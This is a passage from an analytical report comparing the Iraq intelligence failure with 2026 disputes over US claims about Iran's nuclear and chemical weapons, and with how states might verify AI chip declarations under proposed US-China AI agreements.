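| Iran was a week from "industrial-grade bomb-making material" (Steve Witkoff, Trump's envoy) | Secretary of State Marco Rubio said Iran was not enriching uranium |
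| Iranian missiles could "soon" reach the United States (Trump) | The DIA thought in 2025 that Iran might have 60 such missiles by 2035 if it decided to build them |
| Iran posed "imminent threats" (Trump) | American officials with access to the intelligence saw no imminent threat to the United States |

The Arms Control Association's *Did Iran's Nuclear and Missile Programs Pose an Imminent Threat?* (2026) concluded that no evidence supported the claim of an imminent threat. The association opposed the war, but it could cite Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, who had no part in the American debate. Grossi said on 2 March that his agency saw no "structured program to manufacture nuclear weapons". The next day he answered "no" when CNN asked whether Iran had been days or weeks from a bomb.

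The administration's better argument concerned the future threat from Iran. Iran still had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade, and IAEA inspectors had left the country in July 2025. A former American intelligence official told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the agencies were concerned by how fast Iran was rebuilding its missile programme, and that waiting a year might make an attack on Iran harder. This is an argument for a preventive war, fought to stop a danger from growing, but it does not show that Iran was about to attack.

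Officials also disagreed in public about why they had gone to war. Trump first urged Iranians to overthrow their government and then stressed missiles. Hegseth said Iran was building conventional weapons to protect its path to a bomb. Rubio said the United States had known that Israel would attack, expected Iran to hit American forces in return, and struck first to limit the losses. Rubio's explanation, if accurate, hardly depended on any claim about Iran's nuclear progress.

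The Iraq war featured prominently in the debate over attacking Iran, but this did not prevent the war with Iran. The Intercept's *Fool Me Twice* (2026), an opinion article, put American support shortly before each war at 64 percent for Iraq and 21 percent for Iran. A Washington Post poll taken after the bombing of Iran started found 39 percent in favour and 52 percent against. The questions and the timing differed, so the rise from 21 to 39 percent may not mean that many people changed their minds. Memories of Iraq may explain some of the low support, but Trump did not wait for public approval or for a vote in Congress.

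According to The Express Tribune's *Trump ignored top-level warnings before launching Iran war* (2026), Gabbard had warned Trump that killing Iran's leader could bring a hard-line successor to power and close the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Gulf's oil is shipped. O'Neill (2026), in *Iran, Trump, and the Misapplied Label of Intelligence Failure*, argued that the failure at each stage lay in the president's decisions rather than the agencies' analysis.

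If O'Neill is right, Iran was nearly the reverse of Iraq. In 2002 the agencies were wrong, and officials made their conclusions sound more certain than they were. Before the two attacks on Iran, the agencies were cautious, and the president went beyond their findings or contradicted them. A foreign government would therefore do well to judge the agencies' record separately from that of the politicians who speak about their findings. The agencies' caution in 2025 is a reason to trust their next assessment more, but not a reason to believe a president who ignored it.

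### The chemical weapons claims of November 2026

By November 2026 a ceasefire had ended the full-scale fighting, though American and Iranian forces were still exchanging smaller attacks. The new dispute began when The New York Times reported on 3 November that Israel had given Washington intelligence about Iranian chemical weapons. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the report, *Iran may use chemical weapons, Israel warns US, but officials doubt intelligence*, Israeli officials said Iran was considering using such weapons. They believed Iran was quickly developing ways to put them on missiles or smuggle them abroad, and called this more urgent than its nuclear ambitions.

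This time another government was making the accusation, and American officials were divided over it. Some took it seriously, partly because of other recent warnings about Iranian attacks. Others suspected that Netanyahu wanted to draw Trump back into full-scale war, and some recalled the faulty intelligence on Iraq.

Their doubts were narrower than the comparison with Iraq suggests. According to The New York Times, American agencies mostly agreed that Iran was developing chemical weapons, and disagreed mainly about whether its leaders would use them, especially if Iran was not attacked again. The belief that Iran had a programme also predated the Israeli warning. Ynet's *Israel warns US that Iran may use chemical weapons against regional adversaries* (2026) cites a 2024 American assessment that Iran was probably continuing research on chemical and biological agents for offensive purposes.

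Agreement among the agencies is only moderate evidence, since they also agreed in 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. But a claim that a state is doing research is more modest than a claim that it holds hundreds of tonnes of chemical agent, and more likely to be true of a country with Iran's laboratories.

Over the next three weeks, officials made claims of very different strength:

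| Date | Speaker | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| 4 November | A senior Israeli defence official | Iran has no chemical capability that threatens Israel "at this point" |
| Mid-November | Israeli officials, in private talks | Iran has increased its research and carried out tests |
| 18 November | Trump | There is an "indication" that Iran is "looking at" gas and biological weapons |
| 18 November | Rubio | The United States does not face an imminent threat of Iranian attack |
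| 24 November | Israel Katz, Israel's defence minister | Iran has been working to develop and produce chemical weapons since the last campaign |

The official's statement of 4 November, reported in Yehoshua's *Iran has no chemical capability threatening Israel, defense official says* (2026), deserves more weight than most of the others because it did not help Netanyahu's case for war. Israel's own preparations were consistent with it. The military's Home Front Command, which protects civilians, was holding exercises that week with little focus on chemical attack. NV's *Israel warns US Iran may use chemical weapons, but officials skeptical* (2026) added that Israel had not resumed handing out gas masks. A government that expected a chemical attack soon would probably drill for one and hand out masks, although it might hold back to avoid panic, as Zelensky did.

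Netanyahu sent Roman Gofman, head of the Israeli intelligence service Mossad, to the United States in the second week of November. Ravid reported in *Trump weighs strikes on Iran as Israel warns of chemical weapons* (2026) that Gofman met Ratcliffe and Witkoff and argued that if the two countries did not act now, they would have to act later under harder conditions. Some senior American officials were highly suspicious, and one said the presentation felt "driven by an agenda". Officials from both countries told Ravid that Iran had increased its chemical weapons work but could not yet carry out chemical attacks.

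Netanyahu was openly lobbying for war, and after the Israeli elections in late October it was unclear how he could form a majority. According to Ynet, some analysts thought an emergency might help him bring opposition parties into his coalition. These motives make a false or exaggerated accusation more likely, but they do not prove that this one is false. Israel had an equally strong motive in 2007 when it brought photographs of the Syrian reactor to Washington, and the photographs were genuine. This time, according to a regional official, Israel gave Gulf governments its conclusions without supporting evidence.

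Gulf leaders had reasons to reject both the claim and the war. They complained that Israel had not shown them evidence, a specific objection that Israel could answer. They also feared that Iran would retaliate against their oil and gas plants, and they were urging Trump to rely on economic pressure. They would probably have opposed new strikes even if they had fully believed the claim.

Trump made the accusation himself in a Fox News interview broadcast on 18 November, saying Iran was turning to gas and biological weapons because the United States had "shut them out with the nuclear". He gave no evidence. An American official told Ravid that Trump had been briefed on the new Israeli intelligence, so he may have been partly repeating Israel's claim. His remark would count as independent confirmation only if American agencies had reached the same conclusion from their own sources.

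Outside experts could not settle the matter. Al Jazeera interviewed several for an article that Dominican Republic Post also published as *Trump claims Iran is developing bioweapons* (2026). Hamish de Bretton-Gordon, a former British Army officer, thought it would not be surprising if Iran had turned to chemical weapons after the strikes on its nuclear sites. Dan Kaszeta of the Royal United Services Institute, a British research institute, said people had argued about an Iranian programme for decades without a firm conclusion. He added that any country with Iran's industry could in theory make enough for a single local attack, but this describes only capability and is equally true of many countries that nobody accuses.

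Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, answered Trump on 19 November by accusing the United States of following "the same fraudulent script" as in 2003, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran rejects Donald Trump claims of chemical, biological weapons*. He recalled the vial that Powell held up at the Security Council to illustrate the danger of Iraq's supposed weapons, and asked whether the world had learned anything.

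Baghaei's comparison was a fair reminder to ask for evidence, but listeners could learn nothing from it about what Iran was doing. He made a stronger point when he noted that the accusations had moved from nuclear to chemical and biological weapons, although Trump had offered an explanation for the change.

Katz made the Israeli claim openly on 24 November. According to i24NEWS's *Iran is working to develop chemical weapons, Israeli Defense Minister Katz says* (2026), he said Iran wanted chemical weapons to deter its enemies while it rebuilt its nuclear programme. He described the matter as urgent, but said Israel would already have acted if it had judged that a crisis was unfolding. He also said that American and Israeli forces were preparing for a possible strike, and that Trump would decide whether the United States carried one out.

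Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, replied the next day that Israel had refused to join any convention banning nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, while Iran belonged to the treaties and had suffered chemical attacks by Iraq (DeCamp (2026), in *Iran’s Araghchi Slams Israel Over Chemical Weapons Claims*). Israel signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993 but never ratified it. Its absence from the treaty does not affect whether its accusation is true. Iran's membership is weak evidence in Iran's favour, because Syria was also a member when it used sarin in 2017.

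Membership of the Chemical Weapons Convention does, however, let other members check a state's compliance, because any party can ask the OPCW for a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member state. The accused state can limit what inspectors see but has no right to refuse them, and the organisation's Executive Council can block the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The United States could request one, but Israel, as a non-member, could not. No state had used the procedure by 2025, and the reports from November 2026 mention no request.

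An inspection would test some of the claims better than others. Inspectors could probably recognise a production plant or a workshop for filling warheads if told where to look, but they could easily miss a few chemists in a university laboratory, so finding nothing would be weak evidence against the claim about research. The OPCW also faced a budget crisis, due largely to missing American payments, according to a Reuters report cited in *Araghchi* (2026) by Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster. Iran had an obvious interest in repeating this, but the shortage of money would make it harder for Washington to obtain the independent confirmation its claim lacked.

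The reports give little sign that the Iraq precedent determined what Trump did next. On 4 November he was quoted as saying he had no immediate plan to attack, and two weeks later he said he would "see what happens after January 1". Ravid reported that the White House was asking whether any strike could avoid provoking a devastating attack on Gulf oil and gas plants. Officials also argued that economic pressure was working, and mediators from Qatar and Pakistan were still seeking a deal. The earlier war had also hurt Trump politically. After the Republicans lost the midterm elections on 3 November, he told The Wall Street Journal that Iran had been "part of the loss".

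All these reasons for delay would apply even if the chemical weapons claim were true. The memory of Iraq did affect how some American officials heard Gofman and may have kept them from repeating his claims more strongly in public. On 1 December the argument was still going on, and nobody had published evidence that Iran had decided to use chemical weapons. Iran's UN mission was calling on other countries to make Israel join the weapons treaties (Press TV's *Iran urges international community to compel Israel to join WMD prohibition treaties* (2026)).

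## Accusing a rival of an incomplete AI chip declaration

Several groups of researchers have proposed agreements that would limit how rival states build and use the most powerful AI systems. Most proposals rely on controlling AI chips, the specialised processors that train and run such systems. Training the largest models takes thousands of these chips. They are expensive and come from a handful of makers, so they are easier to count than algorithms or data. Each state would declare its chips, and a rival could accuse it of leaving some out.

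### Why the proposals start with a declaration

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose that anyone who owns or uses thousands of AI chips should declare the clusters they own and what they use them for. An inspecting state would then check that the declared uses are accurate, that they follow the rules, that the declared data centres do no undeclared work, and that there are no undeclared clusters. A state that wanted to cheat would pick the check it was most likely to get past, so the system is only about as strong as its weakest check.

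Verification is probably weakest at showing that a declaration is complete. Inspectors can put cameras and power meters in a declared data centre, but not in one they do not know about. To find it, they would have to rely on chip-tracking records, whistleblowers, spies and interviews with staff.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a draft treaty to be led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, and 16 of those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. States would locate existing chips by combining mandatory reporting with sales records, electricity data, intelligence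 and challenge inspections.

Current methods cannot find sites anywhere near that small. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, judge that satellites can find most sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, because their cooling equipment is unusually large for the size of the building. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 can fit in a 12-metre container. The 10,000 figure comes from one study using public images, and intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a state working hard at concealment could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000.

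Small sites could still matter because 1,000 H100s could reach the draft treaty's limit in about 29 days. This assumes each chip runs at 40 percent of its maximum speed of about 10¹⁵ calculations a second.

### The US-China dialogue

No agreement in force requires a state to declare its AI chips. The closest thing to a negotiation is a dialogue that the United States and China announced in September 2026, after President Trump hosted President Xi Jinping at the White House. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two governments planned to discuss AI's risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November. They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents.

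Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing advanced models (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

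Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reported that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. It did not mention chip declarations or inspections. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global AI rules at the same summit.

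Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He also said that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy, and only under licence. That week the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The two presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

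### How a gap can appear with no hidden chips

Researchers outside government already have a rough count of the world's AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten, using data from the research group Epoch AI, put the total at 20.2 million. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them, leaving about 4.5 million, or 22 percent. It attributed 1.12 million of the remainder to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some known but small and others unknown.

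These figures do not show that anyone is hiding chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. They use that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. An official could easily present the limit as a claim that a million chips are hidden, much as the State Department presented Iraq's missing growth media as anthrax.

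To accuse one state, a rival would need a material balance for that state:

expected stock = made at home + bought legally + smuggled in − broken or scrapped − sold abroad

Suppose an American estimate puts China's stock at 1.12 million chips and China declares 1 million. The gap of 120,000 chips would fill twelve sites of the size that satellites can usually find. In the table below, China's declaration is complete and the whole gap comes from American errors. Apart from the 1.12 million total, the numbers are invented.

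| Item | American estimate | True figure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made at home or bought legally | 900,000 | 880,000 | 20,000 |
| Smuggled in | 250,000 | 200,000 | 50,000 |
| Broken or scrapped | −10,000 | −40,000 | 30,000 |
| Sold abroad | −20,000 | −40,000 | 20,000 |
| Stock | 1,120,000 | 1,000,000 | 120,000 |

Estimates of chip production can be wrong because of confusion over what counts as a chip. Huawei's Ascend 910C combines two pieces of silicon, called dies, in one package. An analyst who counted each die as a chip would estimate twice as many chips as Huawei had made. Some dies also fail testing and never go into a working product.

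Smuggling is much harder to estimate. The Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The uncertainty about a single year's smuggling is larger than the gap in this example.

Broken chips are easy to overlook. Meta reported in 2024 that a cluster of 16,384 H100s had 148 faulty chips during 54 days of training. At that rate, about 6 percent would develop faults in a year, or roughly 68,000 in a stock of 1.12 million. Technicians can repair some of these chips, and the maker may replace others under warranty. But each replacement adds a second sale to the maker's records, while the owner still has only one working chip.

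Resale can make it unclear which country's total a chip belongs in. Chinese-owned companies in the United States have leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia, according to a CBS News investigation described in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). American officials also feared that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries abroad to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are more advanced than the H200 (Stanciuc, *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*, 2026). If the United States counted chips by owner and China declared only those on its territory, the two totals would differ even if both were accurate.

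Errors like these often cancel out in part. If the four in the table are independent and each is of typical size (one standard deviation), the typical error in the total is about 65,000 chips:

√(20,000² + 50,000² + 30,000² + 20,000²) ≈ 65,000

If the errors are normally distributed, an honest state would appear to be missing 120,000 chips or more about 3 percent of the time. That chance is higher if the errors are correlated. Analysts who already believe China is cheating may resolve each doubtful figure against it, as American analysts did with Iraq, so that the errors add up.

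### Accusations about Chinese chips and models

American officials have already accused Chinese companies of having chips obtained in violation of American export controls. These are not compliance accusations, because China has no duty to declare its chips to anyone, but they give some idea of how much evidence Washington might publish in a treaty dispute.

The best-known claims concern DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. It reported training the model that made it famous on 2,048 H800s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with earlier export rules. The model was so good that some Americans suspected DeepSeek of having more chips than it reported. In January 2025 Howard Lutnick, then Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, told senators that DeepSeek had bought "tons" of Nvidia chips and found ways around the controls. Earlier that week, Nvidia had said that DeepSeek's computing complied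 fully with export rules.

In June 2025 an unnamed senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around the controls. The official gave no count and would not say whether the attempts had worked. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

The claims became more specific in February 2026, when another unnamed official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwells and that the chips were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government got this information. Nvidia declined to comment, and the Chinese embassy in Washington criticised the United States for politicising trade and technology without answering the claim about the chips.

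The same official expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces of American chips from the model. The prediction may have been sensible, but it made the claim harder to test. If outsiders found no traces, the official could say that DeepSeek had removed them, much as the CIA called Iraq's mobile laboratories "well hidden" when nobody could find them.

That November, researchers reported finding such traces of Blackwells in Chinese AI models (Outlook India, *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models*, 2026). Other researchers can at least try to repeat this test. But even a reliable trace would show only that somebody had trained a model on Blackwells, not how many chips there were, who owned them, or whether they were in China or in a rented data centre abroad.

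The public evidence of smuggling is much better. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips. Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, reported on documents showing that Chinese universities under American sanctions had obtained Nvidia chips.

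Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. He has since left the post and now accepts that chips were diverted, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang finally admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China* (2026). His earlier denials are a reason to be careful about using Nvidia's statements to check Washington's claims, since the company profits from sales and could face penalties if it admitted to a violation. *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) reports that American officials have pointed to gaps in the company's checks on buyers. Treasury Secretary Bessent has also questioned whether Nvidia knowingly sold to shell companies (Tom's Hardware, *U.S. Treasury Secretary questions whether Nvidia knowingly sold AI GPUs*).

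The general accusation that Chinese buyers had obtained smuggled chips was therefore right. But this does not confirm the specific claims about how many chips DeepSeek has and where it keeps them. Officials have not published their evidence for those claims.

The United States has also accused Chinese companies of copying American models. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) mentions a memo by Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, that alleged "industrial-scale" theft of American AI. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies made a similar charge in a public advisory naming six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to The Next Web. The agencies accused them of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chinese officials had reportedly defended this in July as a standard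 technique. It is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use.

Some of the evidence for this charge came from Anthropic, an American competitor. In February 2026 it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third company, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic described how it had linked the accounts to the companies but did not publish the records outsiders would need to check those links.

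Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, can give a company good results with less computing power, and so can better algorithms. An analyst who sees a surprisingly good Chinese model should consider both explanations before concluding that its developer has secret chips.

### How far the comparison with Iraq goes

Applying the Iraq case to AI chips is an argument by analogy. No state has ever declared its AI chips under a treaty, so there has been no false accusation about such a declaration to study. The Iraq case is useful for identifying what might go wrong, but not for estimating how likely it is.

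In some ways chips would be easier to account for than Iraq's anthrax. Inspectors had to estimate anthrax production indirectly, but the most advanced AI chips come from a few factories. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one company, TSMC, makes almost all of the advanced processors and that only three firms make the high-speed memory these processors need. These companies keep sales records, and inspectors can compare the serial numbers on the chips with a maker's list.

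An accuser could also say where to look. A running cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents needs about 100 megawatts of power, so it would be hard to hide. If the United States claimed that China had hidden that many running chips in one place but could not name the site, other governments would have good reason to ask why. This test is weaker for chips spread across many small sites, and it does not work for chips stored in a warehouse, which need no power or cooling.

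Sales records show who first bought a chip but not who has it now, and smugglers rely on that. Serial numbers are not foolproof either. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with diverting American AI servers to China. Prosecutors alleged that the group set up thousands of dummy servers to deceive people checking the stock.

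Smuggled chips would put China in a position much like the cheater's dilemma that Iraq's leaders faced. Declaring them would show that earlier denials were false, help American prosecutors find the suppliers, and perhaps lead to tighter export controls. If China left them out, its declaration would be incomplete from the first day, even if the chips were doing nothing the treaty banned. The treaty could make honesty safer by promising that anyone who declares chips by a set date won't be punished for how they got them. Washington might find this hard to accept, because it would reward smuggling.

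China's government may not know about all of its companies' chips. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that Chinese customs officers had stepped up checks for Nvidia chips at ports, as Beijing pushed companies towards domestic products. A company with smuggled chips could have reason to hide them from both the Chinese and US governments, as Iraq's scientists hid the truth about their anthrax from Saddam. Baker and colleagues suggest holding a government responsible if it fails to report a violation that it could reasonably be expected to detect. This would encourage governments to look for violations, but a government that fails to report one may still not have known about it.

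Unlike Iraq, which had no vote in the Security Council, China and the United States can each veto any action against themselves. Under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, both would also sit on the council that runs the agreement. An accuser could not expect either body to punish its rival. It would have to leave the agreement or persuade other governments to apply pressure, so it would matter a great deal whether those governments believed the charge.

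The United States and China are also commercial rivals. An accusation could justify tighter export controls, slow Chinese AI companies and help American ones. Because the United States would gain even if the accusation were false, other governments would probably discount it. Chinese commentators already suspect that American proposals serve such interests. Before the September summit, state media claimed that Washington wanted talks on AI because it feared China was winning (Asia Times, 2026).

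### Steps between an anomaly and an accusation

People who design AI verification systems already cite Iraq as a warning against escalating over ambiguous technical signals. Baker and colleagues list increasingly serious responses that a verifier could try in turn. It could ask for clarification, carry out a focused investigation, demand closer monitoring in a limited area, demand a temporary shutdown of some clusters, and finally impose partial penalties.

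In the example of the missing 120,000 chips, the United States would first ask how China had counted chips that its companies owned abroad. It might then ask for repair and scrapping records and check a random sample of serial numbers. If these steps explained 90,000 of the chips, only 30,000 would remain in dispute. If China's records contradicted each other, or some sampled chips did not exist, the United States would have evidence beyond the gap itself.

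Before any dispute begins, the two sides should agree on a procedure and on who decides whether there is a breach, which the Security Council left unclear for Iraq. The procedure should also let inspectors close a question when the remaining doubt is too small to matter. Otherwise, Beijing would have little reason to keep answering.

Several of the proposals include challenge inspections like those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. An inspector could count chips and read their serial numbers without seeing the models that run on the chips. Baker and colleagues consider information about who owns chips less sensitive than how the chips are used, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. But a right to inspect may achieve little if governments are as reluctant to use it as they have been under the convention.

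A refusal to let inspectors in would be hard to interpret. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier could either presume a real violation when a state does not cooperate or treat the refusal as a separate breach of procedure. The second option is safer, since Iraq obstructed inspectors even when it had no weapons left to hide. A treaty could punish obstruction without anyone claiming to know what the inspectors would have found.

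The two sides could also measure how often their methods fail. IAEA nuclear inspectors expect small differences between recorded and measured amounts of material, and they calculate how large a difference measurement errors could explain. For AI chips, the United States and China could run a joint trial on a stock whose true size both knew. Testers would secretly remove chips from the list in some rounds and none in others. The results would show how often the method missed hidden chips and how often it raised a false alarm. Baker and colleagues also recommend pilot programmes, and tests in which experts try to defeat the system.

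A verifier can also be too cautious. If a state can explain away every anomaly as a faulty chip or a clerical error, it can cheat with little risk. The next table compares rules for how large a gap must be before the verifier acts, using the typical error of 65,000 chips from the earlier example.

| Gap that triggers action | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of catching 100,000 hidden chips | Chance of catching 200,000 hidden chips |
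|---|---|---|---|
| 65,000 | 16% | 70% | 98% |
| 107,000 | 5% | 46% | 92% |
| 151,000 | 1% | 22% | 77% |

Under the strictest rule, the verifier would hardly ever bother an honest state, but it would miss nearly four in five cases in which a state had hidden 100,000 chips. Better counting would improve both results. Until then, the verifier could ask questions on fairly weak evidence, because a mistaken question does little harm, and require much stronger evidence for a public accusation or a penalty. Officials would have to keep the first questions confidential, because the press could report them as accusations.

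Delay may be more dangerous with chips than it was with Iraq's old weapons. The disputes over Iran's warhead documents and Syria's chemical declaration each lasted a decade or more, but a state with 10,000 hidden H100s could exceed the draft treaty's training limit in about three days. A verifier can demand a temporary shutdown only of clusters it knows about. Some governments might therefore want to act on weaker evidence than they would accept if they had more time, which would make another false accusation more likely.
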